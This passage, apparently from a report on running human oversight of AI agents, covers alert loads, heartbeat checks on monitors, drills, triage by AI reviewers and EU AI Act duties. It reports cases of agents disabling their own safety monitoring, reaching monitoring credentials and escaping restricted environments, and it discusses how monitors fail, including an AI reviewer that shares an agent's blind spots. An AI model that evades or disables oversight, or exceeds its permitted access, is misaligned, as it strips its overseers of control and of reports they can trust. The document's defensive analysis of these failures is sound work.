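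Unclear ownership seems to be common elsewhere too. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 38% said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for monitoring AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. Splunk benefits if companies think they need better monitoring, but it has less reason to exaggerate confusion about who is responsible for it.

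### Checking that the monitor still works

An AI monitor needs a heartbeat check, which FirstEnergy's alarm system lacked. At regular intervals, a harmless test case must trigger an alert on the pager.

Heartbeat tests must not add much to the operator's alert load. A test every ten minutes makes 144 a day, more than the 109 alerts in the example's middle case, so software should confirm most tests, and a person might acknowledge one per shift. As Norway's unseen test message showed in 2011, a test is useful only if a missing reply triggers its own alert.

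With AI agents, the monitor may also stop because the agents interfered with it. In *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, Moon (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed such cases. A missing heartbeat should therefore count as a critical alert and lead to a pause on the same timetable.

The pager and the stop control must also be independent of the agents, with their own accounts, network and computers. Their credentials must be out of the agents' reach, unlike those for OpenAI's monitoring sensors in July. If the people answering the pages write to each other through a company chat system that the agents can also use, they need a telephone number as well, so that a shared fault doesn't stop them from reaching each other.

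### Fewer agents, or more reviewers

A company can hire reviewers, reduce false alarms or run fewer agents. Without a formal limit, it is easy to add agents and leave the reviewers to cope. The limit follows from the number of alerts reviewers can handle:

sessions per day = alerts reviewers can handle per day / alerts per session

Two reviewers on duty at all hours, each spending 70% of the time on alerts, can check about 200 a day. That is enough for about 185,000 sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 20,000 at 1%. At the higher rate, the company in the example would have to cut its use of agents by four-fifths or find more reviewers. A cap also gives engineers a reason to improve the monitor, because a tenfold cut in false alarms would let the same two people oversee about nine times as many sessions.

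A daily cap does little about bursts, which depend on how many agents run at once and what they share. A company could limit how many agents use one service at a time. It could also delay new sessions whenever the oldest critical alert has waited too long, as an air traffic controller might hold back arrivals during an emergency.

### Drills and measurements

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests of its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of real internal traffic. These tests are valuable, but they mostly measure whether the software detects a problem. Drills should also test the operators at the load they would face in a real emergency.

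In a drill, the organisers could, for instance, release 1,200 alerts with one cause, add one unrelated critical alert, and tell the first responder not to answer. They would then measure how long it takes for somebody to read the unrelated alert and for the agents to stop. Responders shouldn't know the date. The drill should include stopping a real but harmless run, since a simulated stop button wouldn't have exposed the fault that let OpenAI's run continue in September.

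A drill also needs a named person who must fix what went wrong and a date for running it again, so that Manchester's experience with exercises isn't repeated.

Between drills, a few measurements can give early warning:

| Measurement | Problem it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Age of the oldest unread critical alert | A warning stuck behind other work |
| Time from alert to confirmed stop | Slow decisions or a broken stop control |
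| Most alerts per responder in any ten minutes | Floods that a daily average hides |
| Share of pages that nobody acknowledged in time | Too few responders, or faulty pagers |
| Serious cases found by checking sessions that the monitor passed | A monitor that misses too much |
| Changes to alert thresholds, and who approved them | Pressure to reduce interruptions |

The age of the oldest unread alert is a better measure than the average waiting time. If responders read 99 alerts within a minute and leave one unread for eight hours, the average wait is still under six minutes.

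The only way in this table to learn about misses is to check some of the sessions that the monitor passed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of software does not flag. With one missed case a day, as in the example, a 5% sample would contain a missed case about every 20 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag a model over the course of training and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue. A rise from five minor alerts a day to 50 should lead somebody to investigate, even if none of the alerts pages anyone.

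### Will staff turn the alarms down?

In the middle case of the example, 11 of every 12 automatic pauses would interrupt harmless work. If the company paused every flagged session until its single reviewer had checked it, harmless sessions would lose about 68 hours a day, which is only 0.07% of the day's work if each session lasts an hour.

Stopping a large training run is different because it may leave many computers idle. OpenAI's pause after the September escape lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The monitoring also adds 20% computing overhead, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors.

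This much review work gives staff a strong reason to raise the threshold for an alert. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the false alarms in the example to 50 a day and lowers the share of serious sessions caught from 90% to 80%. Reviewers would save about eight and a half hours a day, but the system would miss one more serious session a day. Everyone would notice the time saved, while the additional missed sessions might go unnoticed for months.

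In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alert is false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less "without weakening the safeguards". That is a reasonable aim, since people ignore alarms that are usually wrong. But for critical alerts, at least, a user who wants the task finished is a poor judge of whether the agent should continue.

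The team that loses time to pauses shouldn't control the threshold that triggers them. Before any change to the threshold, a separate team should replay past incidents with the new setting and record which ones it would miss. The company can also reduce the pressure to avoid pauses by making them less disruptive, for example by saving a run's progress often and pausing only the agents in the affected group.

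### Systems that cannot simply stop

Pausing is a good default for a coding agent because its work can usually wait. But stopping an AI system that adjusts drug doses in intensive care or balances a power grid could hurt people. FirstEnergy's operators faced a milder version of this problem when they decided against a full restart of their computer system.

Such systems need a different default for when no one answers. The AI could hand control to a simpler program, keep the current settings for a few minutes, or lose permission to do anything that people can't reverse. The best choice depends on the process. Holding a drug dose steady may be safe for ten minutes but dangerous for an hour, so designers have to choose the fallback and its time limit before anyone switches the system on. If no safe fallback exists, the system needs a trained person at the controls, because someone at home with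 a pager may take too long to understand what is happening.

Monitoring after the fact is also too late for some actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation. It warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions.

Requiring approval in advance also creates a queue. If each of the example's 100,000 daily sessions asked for one approval, and each approval took 30 seconds, the work would take 833 hours a day. About 35 people would have to be on duty at all times, and they would probably soon approve almost everything. Companies should therefore require approval only for the few kinds of action that could do serious and lasting harm.

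### AI agents that check the alerts

AI software can check alerts much faster than people can, and OpenAI already relies on it. OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious activity through up to four layers of software before a person sees it. The first layer allows more false alarms so that it misses less, and later layers use more computing power on fewer cases.

Suppose an AI reviewer in the example's middle case dismisses 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. People would then read about 19 alerts a day instead of 109. Almost half would be real, and three hours would be enough to review them all. This large reduction in workload would come with roughly one additional missed case every two days.

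The most detailed evidence for AI triage comes from companies that sell AI tools. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling. An agent investigated and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, so the on-call engineer only had to read it and decide what to do. That is impressive, but it is one investigation that the vendor chose to publish, without saying how often the agent is wrong.

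In Splunk's survey, 62% of respondents often used AI agents to find the causes of faults, and 86% said AI had helped them detect problems faster, but 14% said recovery had slowed. Engineers have to check an agent's reasoning before they trust it, and more than half of respondents had no way to measure whether the agents were right.

In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the president of NeuBird, which sells an AI agent for running incident response, describes customers who received millions of alerts a day and one that ran a 900-person chat channel to sort incidents. The interview was part of the outlet's coverage of an Amazon event, for which the outlet was a paid media partner. The alert counts are plausible, but the article gives no independent test of how well the agent handles that many alerts.

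A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks is particularly dangerous. If the two models were trained similarly, the reviewer may accept the agent's bad reasoning. Suppose it therefore dismisses half of the real alerts. The share of serious sessions that reach a person then falls from 90% to 45%. The number of alerts also drops further, from 19 to about 15, so a manager who looked only at the queue would think the system had improved.

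People can detect the bad reviewer by reading some of the dismissed alerts. If they read ten a day, they would find a real alert about every two days with the bad reviewer and about every three weeks with the good one. This takes less than two hours a day and seems well worth the time.

Other kinds of evidence also help. Kiro's team sends ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathers more evidence when the models disagree. For sensitive work, OpenAI's last software layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Checking the logs seems to be the better safeguard, because models from different providers may still share training data and make similar mistakes.

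Letting AI agents repair faults is riskier than letting them only investigate. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should be the first responders and page a human only for something they can't solve. He has started a company based on the idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that this will often work but worries about cases where agents try to repair a fault they don't understand and make it worse before a person gets involved. That person then has to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

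Hochstein presents this as a prediction and doesn't cite an incident in which it has happened. But it resembles the failure at FirstEnergy, where the automatic switch to a backup server also transferred the fault. Kiro's team limits the danger by giving its agent read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. About 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest.

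AI triage therefore seems worth using to read, group and rank alerts. It could also pause agents, since a mistaken pause is usually easy to undo. It should not close critical alerts by itself or repair the systems that people would need in order to take over.

### Safety cases

Laboratories are starting to write down why they think a training run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

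OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

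It may well be impossible to argue about a new model's behaviour as rigorously as about an aircraft part, but the human response is easier to assess. A company can measure how quickly its staff stop a run during a flood of alerts, just as a power plant can time its operators in a simulator. A safety case that relies on monitoring should include those times, with the number of alerts and responders in each test. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether an alert would lead staff to stop the run or just add to the queue.

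### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties on human oversight and incident reporting. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them in a safe state. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not limit how many systems or alerts one person may oversee, so a company could provide a stop button and still overload the person in charge of it.

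Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article depends on the same definition of high risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed dates.

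Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and to report serious incidents without undue delay. It has applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2026. But as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the law might still cover some of the incident if that model was on the European market at the time.

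OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies European and Californian law, extends risk assessments to internal use of its models "in some cases", to address the danger that a model gets around oversight. This is the right kind of risk to assess, but "in some cases" leaves the company a lot of discretion.

A company could apply Article 73's reporting deadlines to all its models without waiting for the law to require it. OpenAI's notice to the Australian government about the Medicare portal took twice as long as the general deadline allows. The article allows an incomplete first report, so even a company with a long backlog of cases could meet the deadline.
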